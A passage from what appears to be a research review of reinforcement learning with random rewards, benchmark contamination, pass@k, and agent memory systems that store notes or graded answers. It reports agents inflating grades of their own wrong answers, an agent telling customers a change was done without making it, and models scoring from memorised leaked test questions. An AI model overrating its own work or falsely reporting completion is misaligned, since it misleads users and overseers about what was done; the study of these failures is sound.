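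The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked questions in this test, so restoring three layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. But the 78% also suggests that the model could already answer many of these questions and had failed them earlier because of bad luck or the prompt, so a question that goes from wrong to right hasn't necessarily leaked.

Yan and colleagues also built a detector that reads the activity in layer 19 and weakens 50 selected neurons when a question looks memorized. They tested it on 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The detector switched on for 79 of these questions, and the model still answered 109 of the 128 correctly. The detector never switched on for 30 questions from the 2025 AIME or 100 from LiveMathBench. The study provides good evidence that recall contributed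 to the gain, but weaker evidence that recall explains most of it.

### Model strength, and random rewards as a probe

Chen and colleagues thought that contamination was neither necessary nor sufficient for gains from random rewards, and that stronger models cope better with such rewards. A version of Llama trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before the training broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small and probably contaminated model, did not make similar gains. But Chen and colleagues also report that both models the stronger Llama was built from show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out contamination as a cause.

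Their theory calculates how much useful signal a model loses when rewards are random. If n of 16 answers are right, the expected loss is n(16 − n)/16. That gives 4 when 8 answers are right and 3 when either 12 or 4 are, so a model that is usually right loses less than one that is right half the time, but so does a model that is usually wrong. The loss equals the signal that correct rewards would have supplied, because random rewards supply none on average. This could help explain why strong models suffer less from bad rewards, but not why they improve.

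Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the strength account more directly. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from after 5 billion more tokens of selected, more task-focused text. In 16 paired runs, both copies trained on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 and the later copy 13.7. Both copies had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

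They then used random rewards as a probe. These rewards don't tell a model which answers are right, so the size of any gain is a clue to what the model could already almost do. They tested models on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Very early in OLMo's training, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of general training, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a score of 2.5%, while random ones added only 4.3. For the later copy, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a score of 13.5%.

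The probe's results are noisy. Four of the eight runs behind that last figure reached 59.0% to 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for the finished OLMo 2. Still, these problems were synthetic, so recalling leaked test answers can't explain all gains from random rewards.

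Mao and colleagues also replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, every measured score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve, so the training probably strengthened a way of answering that the instruction triggers.

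The 68.5% comes from the run with the best test score out of 32, and picking that run required the correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that a coin toss carries no information about correctness, but the guarantee for a whole procedure holds only if nobody consults the answers when deciding when to stop or which run to keep, so it does not cover the 68.5%. The average over all 32 runs is the fair measure of what random rewards do.

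### New abilities or more reliable ones

A better score after training could mean that the model solves problems it never could before, or that it more often solves problems it used to solve now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

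On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first in 50% of its tries and the second in 10%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of its tries and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one try per problem (pass@1) rises from 30% to 47.5%. With 16 tries per problem, the untrained model almost always solves the first at least once and has an 81% chance of solving the second, so its pass@16 is about 91%. Training made the model more reliable on the first problem, but it can no longer solve the second, so its pass@16 falls to 50%.

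In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with correct rewards. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many tries. They concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

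When k is high, pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. A success on the two-hundredth try is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. Pass@k also overstates the model's value to a user unless a checker can pick out the correct answer. A higher pass@1 at the same cost can be a real improvement even if pass@256 hasn't changed.

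In other experiments, the gains lasted over more tries. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over the original models up to 16 tries per problem (k = 16), while the lead of a smaller Qwen model shrank. Sixteen tries are too few to rule out that the original models could already solve the same problems. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, it has only about an 8% chance of solving it within 16.

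A longer training run gave stronger evidence against the claim that such training can only bring out what is already in the model. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed on every attempt. Even so, no finite number of failures proves that the original's chance of success was zero.

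Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that training succeeds only if the starting model already gives the desired behavior enough probability. Under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If it finds the right answer once in 10,000 tries, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 will contain a right answer. A model's current score is a poor guide to how much it can gain from training. Mao and colleagues compared two copies of OLMo that both scored 3.5%. With the same correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. They did not measure pass@k, and they acknowledge that random rewards may only have taught the model to produce its answers more reliably.

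A model that gets more reliable at single steps can start solving problems it could hardly ever solve before. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen trained with correct rewards did better than the untrained model's best of 16 tries, which they attribute to the model carrying accurate single steps over to longer calculations. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It finishes correctly in about 1.2% of tries, and at least once in 16 tries about 17% of the time. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model succeeds on its first try 67% of the time. This can be described as better reliability on steps or as a new ability to solve whole problems. Samuel's checkers program was similarly hard to classify, because a new game could consist largely of old positions.

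## Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank: stored notes tested again

An agent can also carry experience between tasks by writing notes after each task and reading them during later ones. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank are two established methods for doing this, and the original papers reported clear gains for agents that operate websites. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Salesforce researchers Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested both methods with a stronger agent. Most of the gain disappeared, and on one benchmark, agents did worse with notes than without them when the tasks were shuffled.

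### How the notes get written and used

Both methods run through a series of tasks, and the agent attempts each one with the notes it has collected so far.

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had agents store routines that worked. When the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. A model then extracts workflows from successful attempts only. These are usually shorter than the whole task and have placeholders for its details. For example, an order for dry cat food can yield a workflow for searching Amazon, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. The harness keeps a separate collection for each website and puts all of it into the context whenever the agent works on that site.

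A workflow has a short description and a list of steps, each with the state of the page, the reason for acting and the action. In a sample from the prompt that Ye and colleagues used, the agent finds a software project's top contributors by opening the project's page, clicking "Commits" and then "Contributors", and reading the names. Workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, an agent first stored a workflow for finding a place by its name, and later stored a longer one for getting a place's zip code that began with the same steps.

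*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores advice instead of routines, and draws it from failures as well as successes. A language model again judges each attempt. The note writer is then prompted to explain why a successful attempt worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. Each attempt can yield up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of content. The note writer is told not to name particular websites, so that the advice applies more widely.

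The harness adds the new notes to the store without merging or deleting any. When a new task arrives, it turns the task's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar past tasks and inserts their notes into the system instruction, which the model reads first.

An agent in the Salesforce test wrote a note titled "Use URL or page coordinates as a robust routing fallback". According to the note, when a map site fails to show directions, the agent should read both places' coordinates from the page or its URL, compute the straight-line distance, and multiply it by about 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate the driving distance.

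### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. With workflows, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no workflows written by people. Many of the tasks are variations on one template, so a workflow from one can supply the steps for the next. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller set with only one task from each template. The agent scored 33.2% with workflows, and an agent without them scored 20.5%, so the gain did not depend on repeating tasks from the same template.

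The results on Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each step of a task, are harder to interpret. On websites from unfamiliar domains, the agent's share of correct steps rose from 18.6% to 35.5% with workflows, but its share of fully correct tasks rose only from 1.0% to 1.7%. The agent still got 32.6% of steps right with workflows picked at random from other domains, so most of the gain didn't depend on workflows that fitted the website. The workflows may have taught general browsing habits, but the agent using them also had a different prompt format from the baseline, which could explain part of the gain.

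In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9% and cut the average number of steps from 8.8 to 7.4. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model's score rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. In a separate test on shopping tasks, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes from successes, and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures. The last difference is about six of the 187 tasks.

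### Three benchmarks and repeated runs

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as both the agent and the note writer, in a newer harness. Besides WebArena, they tested on VisualWebArena, where the agent must also understand images, and SCUBA, a set of tasks in customer-management software. They ran every setting three times, whereas earlier work had nearly always reported a single run. They also told the note writer whether each attempt had passed, instead of relying on a model's judgment, which should have made learning easier.

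| Score (%), average of three runs | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, two shuffled orders | 49.1 and 49.8 | 52.4 and 52.9 | not tested |
| ReasoningBank, two shuffled orders | 49.8 and 50.7 | 56.0 and 56.4 | not tested |

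In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23. If the notes made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 23% of such experiments. After three more runs of each version, the p-value fell to 0.07, with averages of 54.2% without notes and 55.6% with them. A small benefit is possible, but these runs don't establish it. The effect also varied by task type, with ReasoningBank gaining 7.0 points on shopping tasks and losing 4.6 on map tasks in the first three runs.

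Notes also often made results vary more between runs. With two methods tested on 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation across runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A lucky or unlucky attempt early in a run leaves notes that affect later attempts, so small differences can grow.

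This evidence is weaker than the count of 17 suggests, because a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. With two other models, the spread rose in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would give. Still, a single run can clearly be misleading, with or without memory. On shopping tasks, identical runs without notes differed by up to 3.7 points, more than the 3.2 points that ReasoningBank seemed to gain from failures.

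A newer model without notes also matched an older model with them. On the 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, GPT-5-mini scored 55.3% without notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 53.9% with them. Stronger agents may gain less from notes about things they already do, but that can't fully explain the smaller gains, because Ye and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own harness. Its score on all 812 tasks rose from 49.0% without notes to 51.0% with them. The original experiment had found a gain of 7.2 points rather than 2.0, from a similar starting score.

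### Easy tasks first

Earlier tests ran the tasks in numerical order. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% once the task numbers exceeded 150. The task writers may have started with simple ones. This order lets an agent fill its store with notes from successes before it reaches the hard tasks, but real users don't send requests in order of difficulty.

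When the tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena became an average loss of 4.5 points, and Agent Workflow Memory lost more than 5. Two other models also did worse with notes on a shuffled order. The open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 40.6% without notes to 37.0% with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 49.0% to 48.0%.

But shuffling doesn't always lower scores. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. Even on WebArena, the effect varied by site. In the first shuffled order, ReasoningBank lost 8.2 points on GitLab tasks and gained 3.1 on Reddit tasks. Shuffling also changes which notes exist when each task arrives, so losing the easy start is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline.

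### Advice the agent could not follow

Ye and colleagues read ReasoningBank's notes and found many that recommended actions the agent couldn't take. The agent could only use a browser, but the note writer lacked this information and kept suggesting APIs, which let programs request data from a site directly. Agents retrieved these notes more and more often as a run went on. Other notes advised asking the user for confirmation, but the test had no user to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

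Some tasks were also ambiguous. One user wrote about teeth grinding and asked to see something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave general medical advice without opening the shop. After learning that it had failed, it wrote a note about asking patients for more details before giving medical guidance.

Correct verdicts would not have prevented every bad note, and some of the verdicts were wrong. In another task, the agent was asked how much the user had spent on a certain day. It correctly answered $0.00, but the automatic checker marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then wrote a note suggesting that missing orders might belong to another account.

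The note about map coordinates came from a successful attempt to check whether a car could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page didn't load properly, so the agent estimated the distance from the coordinates and correctly answered yes. Agents later retrieved the note for other map tasks and used its method instead of the site's own directions. They retrieved it more often in runs that had produced it earlier.

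Ye and colleagues tried to repair the notes by giving the note writer the grading criteria for each finished task, reporting which clicks and entries had failed, and changing the prompt to rule out APIs and requests for confirmation. The score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculate that the repair recovered 31% of the loss, which is roughly correct if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. Measured from the score without memory, the repair recovered about 44%.

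Both repaired scores were still below the 54.8% the agent scored without notes. The repair also used grading criteria, which an agent would rarely have in real use. Some criteria contain the expected answer, so a note could in principle carry part of an answer over to a similar task.

In all these runs the agent remembered, because it stored notes and retrieved them for similar tasks. On WebArena in shuffled order it did not learn, because its experience lowered its score on tasks it had not yet seen. The comparison with an empty store is a removal test, which shows that the notes did harm. Without a swap test, we can't tell how much of the harm came from bad advice and how much from the extra text in the context.

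### Raw records and checked lessons in WorldMind

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, a memory system for agents that do household tasks in a simulator. The agent predicts the result of each action before taking it, and a language model then compares the prediction with what happened. If the two contradict each other, the system writes a rule, for instance that the agent must walk to a container before putting something in it. After a success, the system writes a short workflow. The harness retrieves the two most relevant entries for each new task.

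They switched off one part at a time to see which ones matter, using GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on three sets of tasks. The scores include partial credit for completed subgoals.

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 |
| Raw records of successful attempts | 36.0 |
| Distilled rules and workflows, without the check for contradictions | 33.9 |
| Checked rules only | 46.1 |
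| Checked rules and distilled workflows | 58.9 |

Raw records lowered the score by 9 points, and distilling the experience didn't help by itself. The score rose clearly only when the system both checked its predictions and stored workflows. In another test, the experimenters replaced a fifth of the stored entries with plausible but false rules. The score on the basic set fell from 63.0 to 46.7, below the 55.3 that an ordinary agent scored without memory, so the content of the entries mattered.

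The gain of 13.9 points over no memory is less impressive than it looks, because the agent without memory used WorldMind's own prompt with everything switched off. An ordinary agent without memory averaged 54.7 on the same three sets, only 4.2 points below the full system. When the experimenters shuffled the basic set five times, WorldMind's scores ranged from 53.3 to 73.3. The average of 64.0 was close to the score in the default order, so shuffling didn't hurt it on average. But with that much spread, a gain of 4 points could be due to chance.

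Raw records can also do well. In a second household simulator, an agent using the same model completed 48.4% of tasks with Synapse, which retrieves whole past attempts, compared with 48.8% with WorldMind and 43.6% with no memory. On SCUBA, Synapse scored 33.2%, higher than both Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that storing whole successful action sequences, with duplicates and invalid steps removed, worked as well on WebArena as having a model distill them (35.6% against 35.5%). A full record is probably most useful when the next task closely resembles an old one. The agent can then benefit from it without having worked out a general lesson.

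### Recuris: an empty memory harness and a full one

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that memory can help. It tests a system called Recuris, mainly on customer service. In the benchmark τ²-Retail, the agent handles requests such as returns and exchanges from simulated customers. Recuris gives the agent stored skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs, and a checklist of the customer's goals. A goal counts as done only when the shop's software confirms the change. When the agent drafts an action that would change the database, the harness holds it back and shows the agent the skill for that action.

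A fixed agent, separate from the one that does the work, improves the memory between tasks. It reads the records of failed attempts, decides which part was at fault, and proposes a change to the skills, the checklist, the rules for retrieving skills or the checks. Recuris therefore changes part of the harness as well as the stored notes.

Yu and colleagues first tested four models with and without an empty memory system, and none showed a measurable difference. The largest change was a gain of 5.2 points for GPT-OSS-20B, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +11.6, so a moderate effect on that model remains possible. When they filled the memory, GPT-OSS-20B gained another 10.2 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The other three models gained between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

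The results were better for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the model whose failures had shaped the memory. The improver read failures from 16 tasks, and another 12 were used to screen its changes. On the remaining 86 tasks, which played no part in producing or screening the memory, the model scored 54.1% with the empty version. Yu and colleagues tested nine filled versions from three separate improvement runs. Eight of them gained 9.0 to 17.4 points, each with an interval that excluded zero. A fault kept the agent from retrieving anything from the ninth, and its gain of 3.8 points was within the range of chance.

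That ninth version is an accidental removal test and supports the view that the content produced the gains. The highest gain is partly due to selection, because it is the best of nine versions on the same tasks. The average over all nine, about 10.6 points, is a fairer estimate. The agent also kept its old skills. Accepted changes disturbed 4 of the 42 tasks it had reliably solved before (9.5%), while rerunning an unchanged version disturbed 25.9%.

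The same memory helped some much stronger models. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. The set includes the 28 tasks used to build and screen the memory, but neither model had supplied any of the failures. These results are good evidence that strong models can still gain from stored experience.

In a comparison on the 114 tasks, however, most of Doubao's gain came from the checklist rather than the stored skills. It scored 58.1% with no memory, 60.1% with only the skills, 82.0% with only the checklist and 83.6% with both. Without memory, the agent often told a customer that everything was settled but never made the change in the database. When it had all the skills in its context at every turn and chose when to use them, it scored 65.6%, well below its score with only the checklist. Having the right advice somewhere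 in the context was therefore much less useful than getting it at the right moment. The empty version had no measurable effect on other models, so the checklist probably helped because of what the improver had put into it. If so, much of what the system learned was a better way of keeping track of a task.

With Recuris, the agent used about 25% more text per task than without it, but about 13% less per successful task because it failed less often.

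The improvements also depended on later tasks causing the kinds of failure that the memory addressed. Two tests on unseen tasks from a similar benchmark about airlines, where the agent already did well, showed no measurable gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose command-line tasks have little in common, Yu and colleagues ran the improvement process thirteen times without producing a change that passed the process's own screening.

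## Agents that grade their own stored lessons

In the Salesforce tests, the note writer was given the pass or fail result of each attempt. An agent in ordinary use rarely has an answer key, so it often scores its own answer and stores the two together. When a similar task arrives, the harness retrieves answers with high scores, or shows the model both answers and scores. If the agent scored a wrong answer too highly, it may copy the mistake, give the copy a high score and store that as well.

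Suppose an agent answers questions about a shop's sales by writing database queries, and has stored two of them. One counts sales by order date, which is wrong for this shop, and the other correctly uses the payment date. The agent scored the first 0.9 and the second 0.6. For each new question, the harness picks a stored query with probability proportional to its score. The agent copies that query's choice of date into a new query and gives the new query the same score. The harness adds the new queries to the store after every ten questions.

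The harness picks the wrong query with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the first ten questions go as expected, the agent writes six wrong queries and four right ones, so the store then holds seven wrong and five right. The chance of picking a wrong one rises to (7 × 0.9) / (7 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.6), or 68%. After ten more questions it is about 72%. If the agent had given both queries the same score, the chance would have stayed at 50% on average. If it had correctly scored the wrong query 0 and the right one 1, it would never have copied the wrong one.

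### Measuring the inflation

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measure the inflation of a stored score as

b = r − U,

where r is the score the agent gave and U is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The wrong query above has an inflation of 0.9. They also count how often the harness reuses each entry. If the most inflated wrong answers are also the most reused, the grading error grows with use instead of averaging out.

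The growth depends on how strongly the harness favors high scores. If it retrieves an entry with score r with probability proportional to e^(r/T), a lower T favors high scores more. Raising the scores of wrong answers from 0 to b then multiplies their share of retrievals by at most e^(b/T), which is about 6 when b is 0.9 and T is 0.5. Inflated scores can do harm even when the harness retrieves by similarity alone, because a model may rely more on an answer shown with a high score.

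On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The way the true answers were established varied between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. In one store of 300 answers, Haiku had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were. It had therefore approved at least 45% of its wrong answers there, so the 31% presumably comes from a different set.

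### A second grader with the same blind spots

An obvious fix is to have a better model regrade the answers. Let V be the second grader's score and c = V − U its error. A useful grader's scores correlate with the truth, and its errors don't correlate with the agent's errors. Asadolahi and colleagues tested several graders on the 300 answers and used each one to lower suspicious scores. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

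| Second grader | Its scores and the truth | Its errors and the agent's inflation | Corrected scores and the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A checker that looks up outside sources | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Adding judges barely helped because they made similar mistakes. When all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The checker with outside sources lowered 123 scores without affecting any of the 15 right answers that the agent had approved. Lowering 123 scores at random affected about 13 of those 15 answers and made the store worse.

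A short calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose the harness moves each stored score a fraction α of the way toward the second grader's. The new inflation is

b′ = (1 − α)b + αc.

With α = 0.5, take the wrong query that the agent scored 0.9. If the second grader also gives it 0.9, the inflation stays at 0.9. If the second grader gives it 0.1, the inflation falls to 0.5. For the general case, write the second grader's error as c = βb + η, where η is the part unrelated to the agent's inflation. Then

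b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη.

If β is 1, the number multiplying b is 1 for every α, so the correction removes nothing and adds noise. When β is 0.5, a suitable α still removes part of the inflation, so a grader that shares some of the agent's errors is less useful but can still help. Asadolahi and colleagues call independent errors a necessary condition for correction, but the formula requires only that the grader not fully repeat the agent's errors.

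### Signs of a bad query

The same team tested a correction that needs neither a second model nor the right answers. BIRD is a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by writing queries in SQL, a database language. For each of 1,534 questions, the agent saw its four most similar past attempts with its own grades. The correction, called LUCID, changed a grade from right to wrong if the query showed one of three signs:

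- It crashed, ran out of time or gave different results on two identical runs.
- It returned nothing when the question called for an answer.
- It filtered on a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another memory.

The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID's gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one task order and 3.9 in another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Self-graded memory was still slightly better than none, even though the agent had approved 76% of its own wrong queries.

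LUCID missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored queries. If lowering a bad entry's score gains g on average and lowering a good entry's score loses h, flagging helps when more than h / (g + h) of the flagged entries are bad. If g and h are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a detector can help even if it catches only the obvious cases.

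The evidence that stored errors caused new ones is less certain. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of its retrieved memories were wrong answers marked as right, and 61% when all of them were. The relationship held among simple, moderate and challenging questions. But some databases are probably confusing in ways that those levels don't capture, and a confusing database would lead to both bad memories and bad new answers. Asadolahi and colleagues used the relationship to predict that 45% of the approved memories would end up wrong, close to the 42% they observed. The prediction was 28% if stored errors didn't cause new ones. If confusing databases explain part of the relationship, they also explain part of the difference between the two predictions.

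### Errors that outlast the rule

Even an agent that correctly judges whether it succeeded can misjudge why. An agent in a household simulator might write a needless rule to search the cabinets before using the microwave. It still finishes its tasks while following the rule, so the successes it records all include the search. When it later draws lessons from those records, it may conclude that the search is part of the method and write the rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves both the records and the new rule in place.

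Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They traced each new rule back to the older rules the agent was reading when it produced the records behind the new one. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This fits their account, but some rules may be flagged only because the agent retrieves them on hard tasks, and the data don't show how many rules were in each group.

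An experiment on discarding advice gives stronger evidence that keeping it can hurt. In one design, called Anti-Persistence, the agent stores only records of its attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it either reads similar records directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards afterward. A second version stores the guidance for later tasks.

| Success on held-out tasks (%) | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
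|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld (household tasks) | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop (online shopping) | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Llama scored 29.3% on ALFWorld with no memory and slightly lower with stored guidance. The guidance may have contained errors, or it may have suited a new task less well than guidance written for that task. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Discarding old guidance doesn't fully remove its effects, because records of past attempts still carry them.

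Over nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%. Agents that stored raw records averaged 53.5%, those that stored rules 49.0%, and those that stored both 49.3%. A plain agent without memory averaged about 41%, so even stored rules were usually better than no memory. Anti-Persistence, which discards its guidance, used about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for raw records.

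### Testing a lesson where it should not apply

Another approach is to test each lesson before keeping it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons that agents had written after single tasks. Many raised scores on similar tasks but lowered them on tasks that only looked similar and called for different behavior. Broadly worded lessons did the most harm. For example, an agent that has just booked a return flight might note that it should always fill in two dates before searching. The note would help with other return flights but cause mistakes on one-way bookings.

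Their system, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, requires every lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and which program can check that result. The harness adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent with and without it on three sets of tasks. By default, it accepts the lesson if

- the average score rises by at least 3 points on 8 tasks where the lesson should help,
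- the lesson fails on no more than 5% of 16 tasks chosen to expose misuse, and
- the average loss is no more than 1 point on 16 tasks that the agent could already solve.

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure in the middle set is enough for rejection. A single failure in the last set is also enough on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If a narrower condition would exclude most of the failures, the system rewrites the condition once and repeats the tests. For the flight note, it could limit the advice to round trips.

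In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on similar tasks. These had failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to expose misuse, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. The default limits wouldn't permit a 1.3% failure rate with only 16 tasks, so that run probably used more.

Tang and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the gate removed or replaced. The full system scored 39.8% on WebArena. Without the tasks designed to expose misuse, it scored 37.4%, and the share of accepted lessons that later did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. When a language model replaced the checking programs as judge, the system scored 36.7%. The difference between the two weaker versions is too small to rank them, so using a model as judge lowered the score about as much as removing the misuse tasks.

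### Keeping only rewrites that score higher

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) applies a gate to the agent's whole set of written advice. Its system, RSEA, gives the agent a short strategy, a list of skills and a list of procedures. In each round, the agent attempts some practice tasks and rewrites all three. The harness then scores the rewrite on separate validation tasks. If the score doesn't fall, the next round starts from the rewrite. RSEA also keeps the best-scoring version to return at the end, and replaces it only when a rewrite scores higher. The process starts with no advice, so if no rewrite raises the score, the result is the plain agent.

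RSEA was compared with several other methods, including GEPA, which improves a single prompt; ACE, which adds tips to a list; and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites one page of notes as the agent works. Every method used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the other benchmarks, which include τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks.

| Method | WebShop (0 to 1) | τ-bench (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
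|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.429 | 41.7 | 64.6 |
| RSEA | 0.437 | 40.0 | 69.3 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 0.136 | 36.7 | 70.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.460 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| ACE | 0.453 | 40.0 | 66.9 |
| GEPA | 0.415 | 41.7 | 63.9 |

No method scored highest on every benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet had the highest score on ALFWorld but by far the lowest on WebShop, where the agent did much worse with its notes than with none. A sixth method, Reflexion, which lets the agent write a reflection and retry the same task, reached 76.4% on ALFWorld, and RSEA with retries reached 79.4%. Neither figure is comparable with those in the table, which are for single attempts.

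Nguyen and colleagues attribute Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse on WebShop to its lack of a gate. A gate might well have prevented the collapse, but they didn't test the method with one. Agent Workflow Memory had no gate either, and it had the best scores on both τ-bench and WebShop. Leaving out the gate makes a collapse possible, but it doesn't explain why Dynamic Cheatsheet collapsed and Agent Workflow Memory did well.

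RSEA's gate guarantees that it never does worse than the plain agent only on the validation tasks. On WebShop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA returned the plain agent. The two agents were therefore identical, and the gap between their scores, 0.437 for RSEA and 0.429 for the plain agent, is a useful measure of the noise. On τ-bench, the validation score rose from 20% to 36%, but RSEA did no better than the plain agent on the test. Choosing the best of several rewrites on a small set of tasks partly rewards luck.

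Another experiment used the practice tasks themselves to select rewrites. The chosen version scored 100% on those tasks but only 66.7% on the test. The version selected with separate validation tasks scored 67.3% on the test, and the plain agent scored 63.6%. Using separate tasks prevented a large overestimate of the agent's performance but hardly changed the performance itself.

### What a gate needs and what it costs

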